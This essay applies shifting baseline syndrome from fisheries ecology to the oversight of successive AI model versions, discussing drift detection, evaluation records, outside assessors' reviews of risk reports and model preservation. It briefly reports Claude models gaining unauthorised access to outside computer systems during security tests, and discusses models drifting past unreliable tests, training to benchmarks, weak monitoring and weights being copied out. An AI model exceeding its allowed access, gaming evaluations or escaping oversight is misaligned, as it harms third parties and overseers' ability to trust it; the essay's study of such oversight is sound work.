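# Where the shifting baseline analogy breaks down for AI systems

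## What is shifting baseline syndrome, and why compare AI oversight with it?

In ecology, shifting baseline syndrome is the failure to notice a slow decline because each generation of observers judges change against the state it first knew. The accepted normal therefore moves with the decline. A fisher who starts work after the sea has lost half its fish treats that level as normal and counts losses from there. The next fisher starts with even fewer fish and does the same. Daniel Pauly, a fisheries scientist, coined the term in 1995, and other researchers have since looked for the syndrome among farmers, hunters, birdwatchers and managers of nature reserves.

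The same worry arises about AI systems. Developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may differ a little from the last in what it favours or avoids. Someone who compares each model only with its predecessor could approve many small changes without noticing how much they add up to. But AI developers can do things that no fishery could, such as keeping a word-for-word record of what a model did or running an old model again. How much these advantages help depends on what went wrong in the fisheries, and on how good the evidence is that it did go wrong.

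### Pauly's argument

Pauly's essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, is one page long. In an interview with the ocean conservation group Oceana (*Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, 2017), Pauly recalled writing it in a hurry because a journal editor had a gap to fill.

The argument starts with fisheries scientists, who each take the fish stocks that existed at the start of their career as the baseline and measure later changes from there. Stocks fall during that career, and the next scientist takes the smaller stocks as the baseline, so earlier losses are no longer counted. Over several careers, the profession gets used to the loss of species and sets its targets using reference points from after most of the damage had occurred.

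Suppose a fish stock falls by 30% during each of three scientists' successive careers. Each scientist correctly reports a 30% loss, but over the three careers the stock has fallen by about two thirds (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 leaves 34%). All three are careful and honest, and none of them changes standards mid-career. The baseline shifts when a new scientist takes over and measures losses from the stock's size at that time.

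A profession can have shifting baseline syndrome even when it has plenty of records of the past. In his essay, Pauly complained that fisheries science dismissed old accounts of the sea as anecdotes, while astronomy and oceanography had ways to use old observations. He made the same contrast in the Oceana interview, saying that astronomers will work with an eclipse or a star's position from a Sumerian or Chinese document, but fisheries scientists would refuse a record of a fish bigger than any caught today. "But these are data," he said. So fisheries science lacked an accepted method for comparing a sea captain's remark with a modern survey, and the willingness to believe the result.

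Modern record-keeping can make the problem worse. Pauly's example is the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, which corrects its recent world catch figures for missing data but not its older ones. Past catches therefore look smaller than they were, and so does the decline since. Pauly calls this a "presentist bias".

Old accounts have a weakness that Pauly does not address when he defends them. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, compared written records of wet and dry years in China's Yellow River basin from 1470 to 1900 with a tree-ring index of the same climate. The two agreed only modestly. The researchers then recalculated the tree-ring series to show how unusual each year was within a sliding window of years, instead of within the whole four centuries. Agreement with the written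 records improved, mostly when the window was 20 to 40 years long, or roughly a generation. Chroniclers seem to have called a drought severe when it was severe by the standards of their own lifetimes.

The effect is small. Averaged over two-century stretches, the best window was 33 years, which raised a low correlation by about 20%. Over the full period, the gain was only about 5%. The tree rings are also a rough guide, with a correlation of 0.35 against twentieth-century instruments. Still, the finding suggests a distinction that will matter for AI. A fish's length is a measurement that means the same to any later reader, while calling a drought "severe" is a judgment that depends on the writer's own baseline.

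### Two forms of amnesia, and what would prove them

In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009), Sarah Papworth and colleagues split the syndrome into two forms. In generational amnesia, newcomers never learn what earlier observers knew. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change come to believe that things were always as they are now.

The fishing town of Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, is a clear example of generational amnesia. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that 73% of older beach-seine fishers there regarded one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare in the area. Fish that older crews ignored or used only as bait have become main targets.

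Findings like this are hard to interpret, so Papworth and colleagues set conditions for identifying shifting baseline syndrome. First, the environment must have changed enough for people to notice, so researchers need biological data as well as interviews. Without that data, a gap between older and younger people's accounts could equally come from what Papworth and colleagues call memory illusion, in which older people remember an abundance that never existed. The second condition depends on the form of the syndrome. To show generational amnesia, a study must find that people of all ages describe the present correctly but differ, by age or experience, in what they believe about the past. To show personal amnesia, it must find people who are unaware of any difference between past and present, whatever their age.

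Their best case was a village in Yorkshire, where they asked 50 people which birds were most common now and which had been most common 20 years earlier, then checked the answers against bird counts. Older residents were better at naming the three most common species of the past, as generational amnesia would predict. 36% of the participants named the same three species for both periods. Guessing could also produce identical answers, but the people who saw no change tended to name the birds that are common today, as one would expect if their view of the present had replaced their memory of the past.

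This survey is small, and it is almost the only evidence for personal amnesia. Jones (2021) reviewed the field in a doctoral thesis, *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, and found no other study that had demonstrated it. The limited evidence matters for the comparison with AI because models change within months, so the same staff may oversee many versions in a row. Personal amnesia could affect them without any turnover, whereas generational amnesia could do so only as colleagues leave and new ones arrive.

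The most famous study of the syndrome does not meet the conditions. In 2005 Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues surveyed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish had declined steeply over 60 years. When asked what had once been plentiful but was now depleted, the young fishers listed only a fifth as many species as the old ones did, and a quarter as many fishing sites. Some of the old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as the young fishers had on theirs. Jones argues that this does not confirm the syndrome, because the researchers assumed that people's perceptions follow directly from their age and did not test those perceptions against matching biological data. Longer experience could also produce such differences, even if nobody had forgotten or failed to learn anything. A fisher with 50 years at sea has seen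 more places decline than one with five, and has had more days on which to set a record. Better evidence for the syndrome is that few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common.

*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) compared 330 people's answers to online questionnaires about ten British bird species with long-term monitoring records. Older participants' beliefs about the past agreed significantly better with the records than younger participants' did. Older people were also more likely to see a need for conservation action for three declining species, so the lost knowledge seems to affect what people want done. But the ability to recognise birds by sight was even more strongly associated with an accurate view of population trends than age was, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there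 an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020). Participants reported getting that information from experience or from books. Young people who learn about birds may therefore at least partly escape the syndrome.

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) is the widest survey of the evidence. It covers 73 studies with 77 measures of what people of different ages believed about environmental change. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures that pointed clearly one way or the other. This included 22 of 23 measures for the depletion of natural resources, mostly fisheries, and 24 of 31 for climate.

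Those numbers are lopsided, but they reflect only the direction of each difference, so a tiny difference in a weak study weighs as much as a large one in a good study. Most of the studies also lacked the precise data on past conditions at their sites that Papworth and colleagues asked for, although Soga and Gaston think memory illusion is unlikely to explain much, because nearly all the sites really were deteriorating. They also warn that fisheries studies with no age effect may have gone unpublished. Every study in the review surveyed old and young people at a single moment, so none tracked whether a population's idea of normal fell over the years, which is what the syndrome is supposed to consist of.

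The most awkward finding for anyone applying the idea to AI concerns environmental managers. In *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021) interviewed 44 people who manage, monitor or set targets for birds in England, some of them volunteers. Experience had no significant effect on what they believed about the current, maximum or target numbers of any of six species. The sample was small, but the researchers calculated that any effect found in a larger one would be too small to matter in practice. The interviewees' work involves counting birds, and they resemble AI company staff more closely than fishers or casual birdwatchers do. Counting may protect them from the syndrome, but the study did not test that.

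It is well established that older and younger people believe different things about the past, and in a few studies with proper data the difference looks like lost knowledge. There is little evidence that people forget changes they lived through, and even less that trained observers who have data show the syndrome.

### The same worry about AI models

People applied Pauly's idea to other subjects long before AI oversight became a topic. In the Oceana interview, the environmental writer George Monbiot used it to explain why people put up with the erosion of democracy, saying "you normalize whatever surrounds you." Applying it to AI requires defining a few terms.

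An AI developer releases a model in successive versions. A version consists mainly of its weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the weights and the right software can run that version again. Many developers also publish a specification, which some call a constitution, describing how their models should behave. Developers check how a version actually behaves with evaluations, which are sets of test situations in which a rule, a person or another AI system scores what the model does. Value drift is gradual change across versions in what a system favours or avoids, whether or not anyone intended it.

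The worry can then be set out as an argument:

1. Each new version differs slightly from the last in what it favours or avoids.
2. Over many versions these differences add up in some direction instead of cancelling out.
3. The people who decide whether a version is acceptable judge it against the version they are used to.
4. So every version passes, and after enough of them the developer is running a system that the same people would have rejected at the start.

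Whether the differences between versions of an AI system accumulate is an open question. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal discuss a strong form of the claim that they do, called the "Alignment Drift Hypothesis". It holds that a system which starts out aligned, with the behavior and dispositions its developers intend, will generally drift out of alignment after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for good scores on fixed but unreliable tests. They think the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents. In their small experiment on models that have since been superseded, one model barely drifted under repeated fine-tuning (further training), while another got worse and then better again. They also simulated a population of 10,000 agents and found that drift slowed over time because the agents that drifted quickly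 were the easiest to catch and remove.

Clymer and colleagues' hypothesis is close to the shifting-baseline worry but has a different cause. They describe models that get past unchanged tests, whereas Pauly describes a change in what observers of fish stocks consider normal. An AI developer could have both problems at once, but they need different remedies. Better tests would help against a model that gets past the old ones, but would do little for a team that has come to regard the results as fine.

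The ecological evidence bears on the claim about what people judge against, and it is mixed for professionals, as the bird managers show. Something similar has been reported at companies that use AI. A commentary that the software developer Simon Willison shared in December 2025 describes organisations that relax or skip human oversight of AI systems because "it worked last time". The commentary is about security and describes people becoming less cautious, so the pattern is related to shifting baseline syndrome but is not an instance of it.

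### Two ways of comparing versions

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its models are becoming more likely to flatter users. It writes an evaluation with 100 situations in which an honest answer would disappoint the user, and counts how often the model flatters instead. Version 0, the original model, flatters in 10 of them. Each later version flatters in 2 more than the version before it. The developer has set an alarm for when two versions' counts differ by more than 5.

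In stepwise comparison, the developer checks each version only against the one before it. In fixed-reference comparison, the developer checks each version against the same early version or standard, here version 0.

| Version | Flattering answers out of 100 | Change since the previous version | Change since version 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 | 6: alarm |
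| 10 | 30 | 2 | 20: alarm |

The stepwise alarm never sounds, even though by version 10 the model flatters three times as often as it did at the start. The fixed-reference alarm sounds at version 3. In general, if each version moves by *d* points and the alarms are set to sound at a change of more than *T*, the stepwise alarm never sounds as long as *d* is no larger than *T*. The fixed-reference alarm sounds at the first version *n* for which *n* × *d* exceeds *T*.

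Lowering the stepwise alarm's threshold to 1 point, say, would not solve the problem, because scores vary by chance. If version 0 has a one-in-ten chance of flattering in each situation, its score will typically vary by about 3 points from one run to the next (the square root of 100 × 0.1 × 0.9), even though the model hasn't changed. An alarm set at 1 point would often sound for no reason, and people would learn to ignore it. Using more test situations would reduce the noise but would be more expensive, and a small enough drift could still go undetected. The same noise could make the fixed-reference alarm sound a version or two early or late, but this matters much less because the gap it measures keeps growing.

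Pauly's scientists fall somewhere between the two methods, because each kept a fixed reference for a whole career and then a successor reset it. The equivalent here is a reviewer who joins the company at version 8, takes 26 flattering answers as normal, and finds at version 10 that the number has risen by 4, which is too small a rise to trigger the alarm.

The example assumes that every version moves in the same direction. If each version instead moved 2 points up or down at random, the typical distance from version 0 after ten versions would be about 6 points (2 × √10) rather than 20, so there would be far less drift to miss. The choice of method therefore matters more in practice if real value drift has a consistent direction, and nobody has settled whether it does.

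AI researchers already use the idea of comparing a system with a fixed reference. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for systems that take part in improving themselves, includes an index of how far behaviour has diverged from a baseline. But an alarm based on such an index shows only that behaviour has changed. Developers routinely change their models on purpose, and a rise of 6 points on some evaluation may be exactly what they wanted, so someone has to decide whether the change is acceptable. If version 3 sets off the alarm and the team approves it as the new reference, the next alarm will come at version 6. If the team does the same then, the next will come at version 9, and the baseline will be shifting again, only in longer steps.

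AI developers have three advantages over fisheries scientists. They can keep exact records of what their models did, whereas Pauly had to plead for the use of captains' stories. They can rerun an earlier model if they have preserved its weights, but no marine biologist can go back and count the fish of 1880. They can also write their standards down in a specification, so newcomers don't have to infer what is normal from what the current version does. Each advantage has to be tested against how the syndrome works. Fisheries scientists had old records and would not use them, and written arrangements don't guarantee protection either. *Recovering what?* (Gilchrist, Glentworth and Thornhill, 2025) argues that Britain's national parks suffer from an institutional form of the syndrome as well as a personal one, and that the frameworks that created protected areas may themselves hinder nature's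 recovery.

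## How complete are the records of past AI behaviour, and who can read them?

Most of what a language model does is produce text, which a computer can store without loss. A developer can keep full transcripts of what users or tests put to the model and what it wrote or did in reply, as well as evaluation scores and the individual answers behind them. It can save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights from particular moments in training, including the version it releases. It can also keep its old system cards, the documents developers publish with new models to report their test results.

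Developers don't keep all the records they could of how their AI systems behaved, and they publish only a small part of what they keep. The records are also useful only if someone reads them.

### Transcripts that nobody had read

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes searching its stored transcripts for cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems during security tests. The tests were presented to Claude as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic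 then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, but the evidence was still intact when someone looked. The transcripts had been just as complete in February, but Anthropic found the missing set only while preparing material for an outsider to read.

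Outsiders normally see much less than this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long, but the public version has redactions and refers to one of the models it covers only as "Model 2". Ten years from now, someone who wanted to place that model in a series would need the company's help. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that researchers at AI companies read one another's system cards and risk reports to learn how competitors train and monitor models, but that these documents generally lack the detail to be really useful.

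### What a series of scores can reveal

A better record would give the results of the same tests on successive versions of a model. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a record for four families of chat models that anyone can download: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They wanted to know whether a buyer could still rely on a family's published safety scores after a new version had replaced the one tested.

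They gave five tests to 12 models, three successive generations from each of four families. The tests cover truthfulness, social bias (two tests), toxic language, and the refusal of requests, including harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. Every model answered the same 200 questions from each test in three different wordings, for a total of about 36,000 answers. Each family has two steps between adjacent generations, which makes 40 transitions across the four families and five tests.

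The average change in score was 8.0 percentage points, ignoring direction. Scores would change somewhat even if the models had become no better or worse overall, because a model can do well or badly on a particular set of questions by luck. To estimate how much, Fan and colleagues averaged the accuracy of each family's three generations on each test and wording. They then simulated 5,000 sets of results in which every generation had that underlying accuracy. The average change in the simulations was 2.2 points, so the observed average was about 3.6 times as large.

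A rough calculation gives nearly the same reference figure. Each score rests on about 600 answers (200 questions in three wordings). If a model gets about half of them right, its score has a standard error of about 2 points (√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 600)), and two such scores will differ by about 2.3 points on average. But this treats the three wordings as independent, and a model that gets a question right in one wording will often get it right in the others. If the extra wordings added no information, each score would rest on 200 answers, and chance alone would produce an average difference of about 4 points, half the change that Fan and colleagues observed.

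Fan and colleagues point out this problem themselves. They also note one that works in the opposite direction, because giving every model the same questions removes some of the luck. The reference figure could therefore be too low or too high, and they offer the ratio as a description of size, not as a test of statistical significance. They did not measure how much the results depend on which 200 questions they drew. The exact calculation would need each model's answer to each question, but they had saved only the totals, even though they had set out to build a record of change over time. They have since changed their software to keep every answer.

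The scores fell in 19 of the 40 transitions, or 47.5%. A buyer who assumed that a newer model would do at least as well as the old one on these tests would have been wrong nearly half the time. On the truthfulness test, the average step was a fall of about 3 points, but the families followed very different paths:

| Family | First generation (% correct) | Second | Third | Change from first to third |
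|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 41.8 | 39.8 | 50.8 | +9.0 |
| Qwen | 42.5 | 51.3 | 24.7 | −17.8 |
| Mistral | 50.8 | 51.2 | 50.0 | −0.8 |
| Gemma | 44.8 | 35.2 | 29.7 | −15.1 |

Gemma's results resemble the pattern that worried Pauly. Comparing the third generation only with the second shows a fall of 5.5 points, about a third of the total fall since the first.

Gemma's steady fall is not typical of the set. If changes built up in a consistent direction, the average gap between first and third generations would be about 16 points, twice the average step of 8. If each step went up or down at random, the gap would be about 11 (8 × √2). In the scores Fan and colleagues published, the average gap is 10.8. Both steps went in the same direction in 9 of the 20 series, about as many as chance would produce. These scores show little sign that value drift has a direction, but two steps per family are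 too few to settle the question.

The results may not apply to the models that matter most. The largest model in the audit has 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Four of the five tests were non-standard versions, and Fan and colleagues exclude closed commercial models from their conclusions. They also can't say why the scores changed, because developers altered the training data and methods between generations and sometimes made the models bigger. Size was not the main reason, since scores still changed by an average of 7.7 points between models of the same size. A score can also change without a change in values. For example, a model can do worse on a truthfulness test because it knows less.

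Fan and colleagues conclude that anyone who publishes a safety score should give the exact checkpoint and test date, and should repeat the test for each materially new release. Without those two details, later readers can't tell which version the score belongs to or include it in a series.

### What nobody thought to measure

Evaluation scores cover only the traits that someone chose to test at the time. The audit did not test for flattery, so the scores from its 36,000 answers could have stayed exactly the same even if all four families had begun to flatter their users three times as often.

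People can search transcripts later for behaviour that nobody was looking for when the model ran. But transcripts cover only situations that arose. If nobody asked an early version of a model to criticise a user's business plan, its transcripts can't show how gently it would have done so.

A test can also stop being informative while people go on recording its results. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score so close to the maximum that further improvement barely shows. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies report, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as intended. Steady good scores could therefore mean either that nothing has changed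 or that the test no longer detects the changes.

### When the developer keeps the record

Fan and colleagues could audit all 12 models without permission because the weights are public. The company that changes a closed model also decides what to test, which results to keep and which to publish. Even if it makes these choices honestly, outsiders may get a misleading picture.

METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI taking over research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used its model, and METR found a small error in Anthropic's summary, which had counted one missing answer as negative. METR's larger complaints about the survey included its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence and considered the report's own evidence inadequate.

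The August report is a more serious case. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review, used only Anthropic's internal version, which included examples withheld from the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They considered the report nowhere near adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

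Something similar happened with the report's estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that a figure above 2 was plausible. The two versions are consistent, but the public one left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

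### What outside assessors can see and say

Outside assessors could fill some of these gaps, but their access and the rules about what they may publish changed several times in 2026. Early in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond the exceptions noted in the report.

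Anthropic could veto publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed the draft. Anthropic had meanwhile announced different terms for future work in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which promised a METR team access like that of employees. The company said it didn't publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Under the terms reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic can require redactions in categories of sensitive information set out in advance, but it also decides what belongs in those categories.

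METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which few readers of old catch statistics ever did, but they can't check the conclusions themselves.

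In the same October announcement, Anthropic said that besides METR it was working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic had also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR had too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies to hold Anthropic to account, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it gave METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic has since published its terms and given up its veto, but this answers only part of the objection because the company still decides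 what counts as sensitive. Still, the earlier comparison of the two risk reports suggests that even assessors with limited independence can find things that the public version leaves out.

Cotra, who has worked on a METR investigation, argues that assessors should publish their evidence as well as their overall judgment, so that outsiders can tell whether they investigated well and other scientists can reach their own view. This argument is especially strong for records meant to last. A finding that risk was "low" in July 2026 depends on what its writers considered low at that time, just as the Yellow River chroniclers' "severe" droughts depended on what they considered severe. A later reader would need the evidence to judge the risk again, and without it would have to guess what "low" meant. Even METR's fullest reports leave things out. Cotra says the team published its methods for investigating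 an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, but not its prompts or code.

Changing assessors or methods can also break the continuity of the record. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights. One mediocre test repeated every year could be more useful for detecting slow change than four good assessments by four organisations.

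### Official figures that hid a decline

Fisheries had the same problem with figures that came from the parties responsible for the fishing. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) bases its catch statistics on annual submissions from its member countries. According to a 2001 paper by Watson and Pauly, cited in Pauly's 2016 lecture slides *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, the world's catch had been falling since the late 1980s, but China's over-reporting hid the fall for years.

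Most other countries made the opposite mistake by leaving out some of their fisheries, especially small-scale ones. A fishery with no figures counts as a catch of zero in the total, much as Anthropic's missing survey answer became a negative one. Pauly had worked with the FAO's numbers for decades, believing that their errors, except for China's, were more or less random. He came to think they were strongly biased downwards.

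A constant bias distorts trends less than a changing one. If a country always reports half its catch, its figures will be too low but will still fall by 20% when the catch does. China's over-reporting could hide the decline only because it grew. Likewise, AI records are harder to compare over time when the share of evidence that companies withhold changes. METR reported few important redactions in its early pilot and a great many in its November assessment. Someone who compared only the published evidence could mistake a change in what Anthropic would reveal for a change in the models.

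Fishing leaves traces outside the official figures, in sources such as household surveys, nutrition studies and news stories. Pauly and a large network of collaborators used more than 4,000 publications to reconstruct the catches of about 150 countries and their territories from 1950 to 2010. In the Bahamas, the reconstructed catch was 2.6 times the reported one. Worldwide, the reconstructions confirmed that catches had been falling for two decades, and showed a steeper fall than the official data did.

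Outsiders can gather evidence of how a released AI model behaved. Its users have their own copies of conversations, and other organisations can test the model and publish what they find. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Outsiders have much less evidence when a company uses a model only internally.

For people with full access to a developer's files, AI records are a different kind of evidence from catch records. A transcript is a copy of the behaviour itself, and people can use it to answer new questions years later, whereas a catch figure is a total that someone estimated and passed on. For outsiders, the difference is only a matter of degree. They get more detail than the FAO ever got from its members, and METR can at least tell them when something important is missing, but they still depend on what the developer decides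 to release. They may be worse off than Pauly was when they study models that never leave the company, because there are few household surveys or newspaper stories from which to reconstruct what those models did.

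## Can an earlier model be rerun as a fair comparison?

A developer that has kept an early model's weights can fill gaps in the old transcripts by asking the model questions that nobody asked at the time. If the newest version praises bad business plans, the developer can write 500 bad plans, give them to the version from three years ago and see whether it praises them too.

A rerun is still a new experiment. The comparison is fair only if the old model behaves as it used to and the test treats both models alike, and developers can't assume either.

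### Ancestors in the freezer

Biologists have a close equivalent in frozen bacteria. In February 1988, Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day since then, apart from a few interruptions, researchers have moved 1% of each culture into a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold before they run out of sugar. The bacteria go through six or seven generations a day, and the populations have passed 75,000 generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample, which they can later thaw and grow again.

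To find out how far a population has evolved, the researchers put revived ancestors and their descendants into the same flask and count both a day later. Relative fitness, *w*, is the ratio of the two growth rates:

*w* = ln(descendants at end ÷ descendants at start) ÷ ln(ancestors at end ÷ ancestors at start)

If the descendants multiply 200-fold while the ancestors multiply 50-fold, *w* is 5.3 ÷ 3.9, or about 1.35. Ancestors and descendants look alike under a microscope, so one side carries a genetic marker that changes the colour of its colonies. The marker gave neither side an advantage when the researchers competed marked ancestors against otherwise identical unmarked ones. They also grow both competitors in the experiment's medium for a day beforehand, so that the ancestors don't lose just because they were frozen.

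Researchers later used the frozen samples to answer a question that nobody had when the samples were frozen. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in the medium all along. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported regrowing bacteria from many points in that population's past to see which could evolve the ability again. None from the first 15,000 generations did, but some from later generations did. An unnoticed mutation had apparently made the change possible by generation 20,000.

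AI developers can copy most of this design, but they face two problems that Lenski's team didn't. Model weights can't run without hardware and software that someone has to maintain, whereas a bacterium contains the machinery it needs to grow. A newer model's training may also have included the test, a kind of preparation that isn't possible for bacteria.

### Who can still run the old models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use when retiring it, and to store the answers. The commitment doesn't mention the software, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) or safety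 filters that were used with the weights while the model was in service.

An earlier model may no longer be available to rerun. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with their number, so it still retires them. On its page *Model deprecations*, the company promises at least 60 days' notice and lists among the drawbacks of retirement that "Researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies."

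Outsiders lose access to earlier models quickly. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, a year after the date in its name. In early December 2026, the oldest model Anthropic listed as active was Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. An outsider using the company's ordinary service could therefore compare the newest Claude only with models from the previous 14 months or so, though partners such as Amazon set their own retirement dates.

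Claude Opus 3 is the one exception. It was released in March 2024 and retired on January 5, 2026, but paying users of Anthropic's chat service can still talk to it, and researchers can apply for API access. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it intends to approve these applications liberally, but it makes no such promise for other models. Opus 3 is a useful reference point because Anthropic considered it the company's most aligned model up to then. But outsiders who rely on it have one model from early 2024 and none from roughly the next year and a half.

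Other developers seem to promise less. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, went through the public documents and contracts of six companies and summarised what each says about retiring models. A promise to preserve weights appears in that summary only for Anthropic. What the others offer, at most, is notice:

| Company | Notice it states for generally available models | Notice it gave for a model in the study |
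|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still active |
| Google | None | About 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Together AI, which hosts other companies' models | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date on record (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. Models with public weights, such as those Fan and colleagues tested, avoid this problem because anyone with a copy can keep running them.

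Some models may also be too dangerous to keep. Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, imagines a company discovering, months after release, that its model is extremely good at something like designing biological weapons. Keeping the weights could then be reckless, because a thief might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. A reader replied that the company could store them offline under heavy security, let safety researchers study them for a while, and then delete them. If companies followed Häggström's advice, the surviving models would not include those that had turned out worst, so a history based on reruns would look better than what happened.

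### An audit that outlived its models

Facchini's main question was whether a fairness audit of an AI model still describes that model a year later. Facchini gave several models a startup pitch and asked them, as a venture fund might, whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed to suggest different genders, origins and levels of education. Each run tested 216 kinds of founder 25 times each, for a total of 5,400 calls to the model. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in all.

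Only one of the four original models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under its old name in the second round. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that Facchini had used. Facchini had accessed GPT-4.1 under a dated name that is supposed to refer to one fixed version. OpenAI has since announced that it will shut this model down in January 2027.

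Facchini sent GPT-4.1 byte-for-byte identical prompts in each round and got different results. The table gives five of the nine effects in the audit. Each effect is the difference between two groups' average investments, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts, so 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

| Effect on the amount GPT-4.1 invested | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
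|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university rather than non-elite | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French name rather than white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Woman rather than man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Chinese university rather than American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university rather than American | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as the sample. If every call counts separately, the advantage of an elite university fell significantly over the year. But the audit used only 36 founder names, and a model may react to a particular name for reasons unrelated to gender or origin. When Facchini treated the names as the sample and corrected for testing nine effects, none of the nine had changed significantly on its own. The overall pattern had still changed significantly in a joint test (*p* = 0.005). The October repeat supports this, because the elite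 advantage moved by 0.01 in five weeks, compared with 0.10 over the year.

The results can't show why GPT-4.1 changed. Facchini calls it version drift when the provider keeps the same model behind a name but changes how it serves that model, for example by altering the hardware, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. OpenAI says that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, which would be version drift. But Facchini's software didn't record which model answered in 2025, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so an unannounced replacement is also possible.

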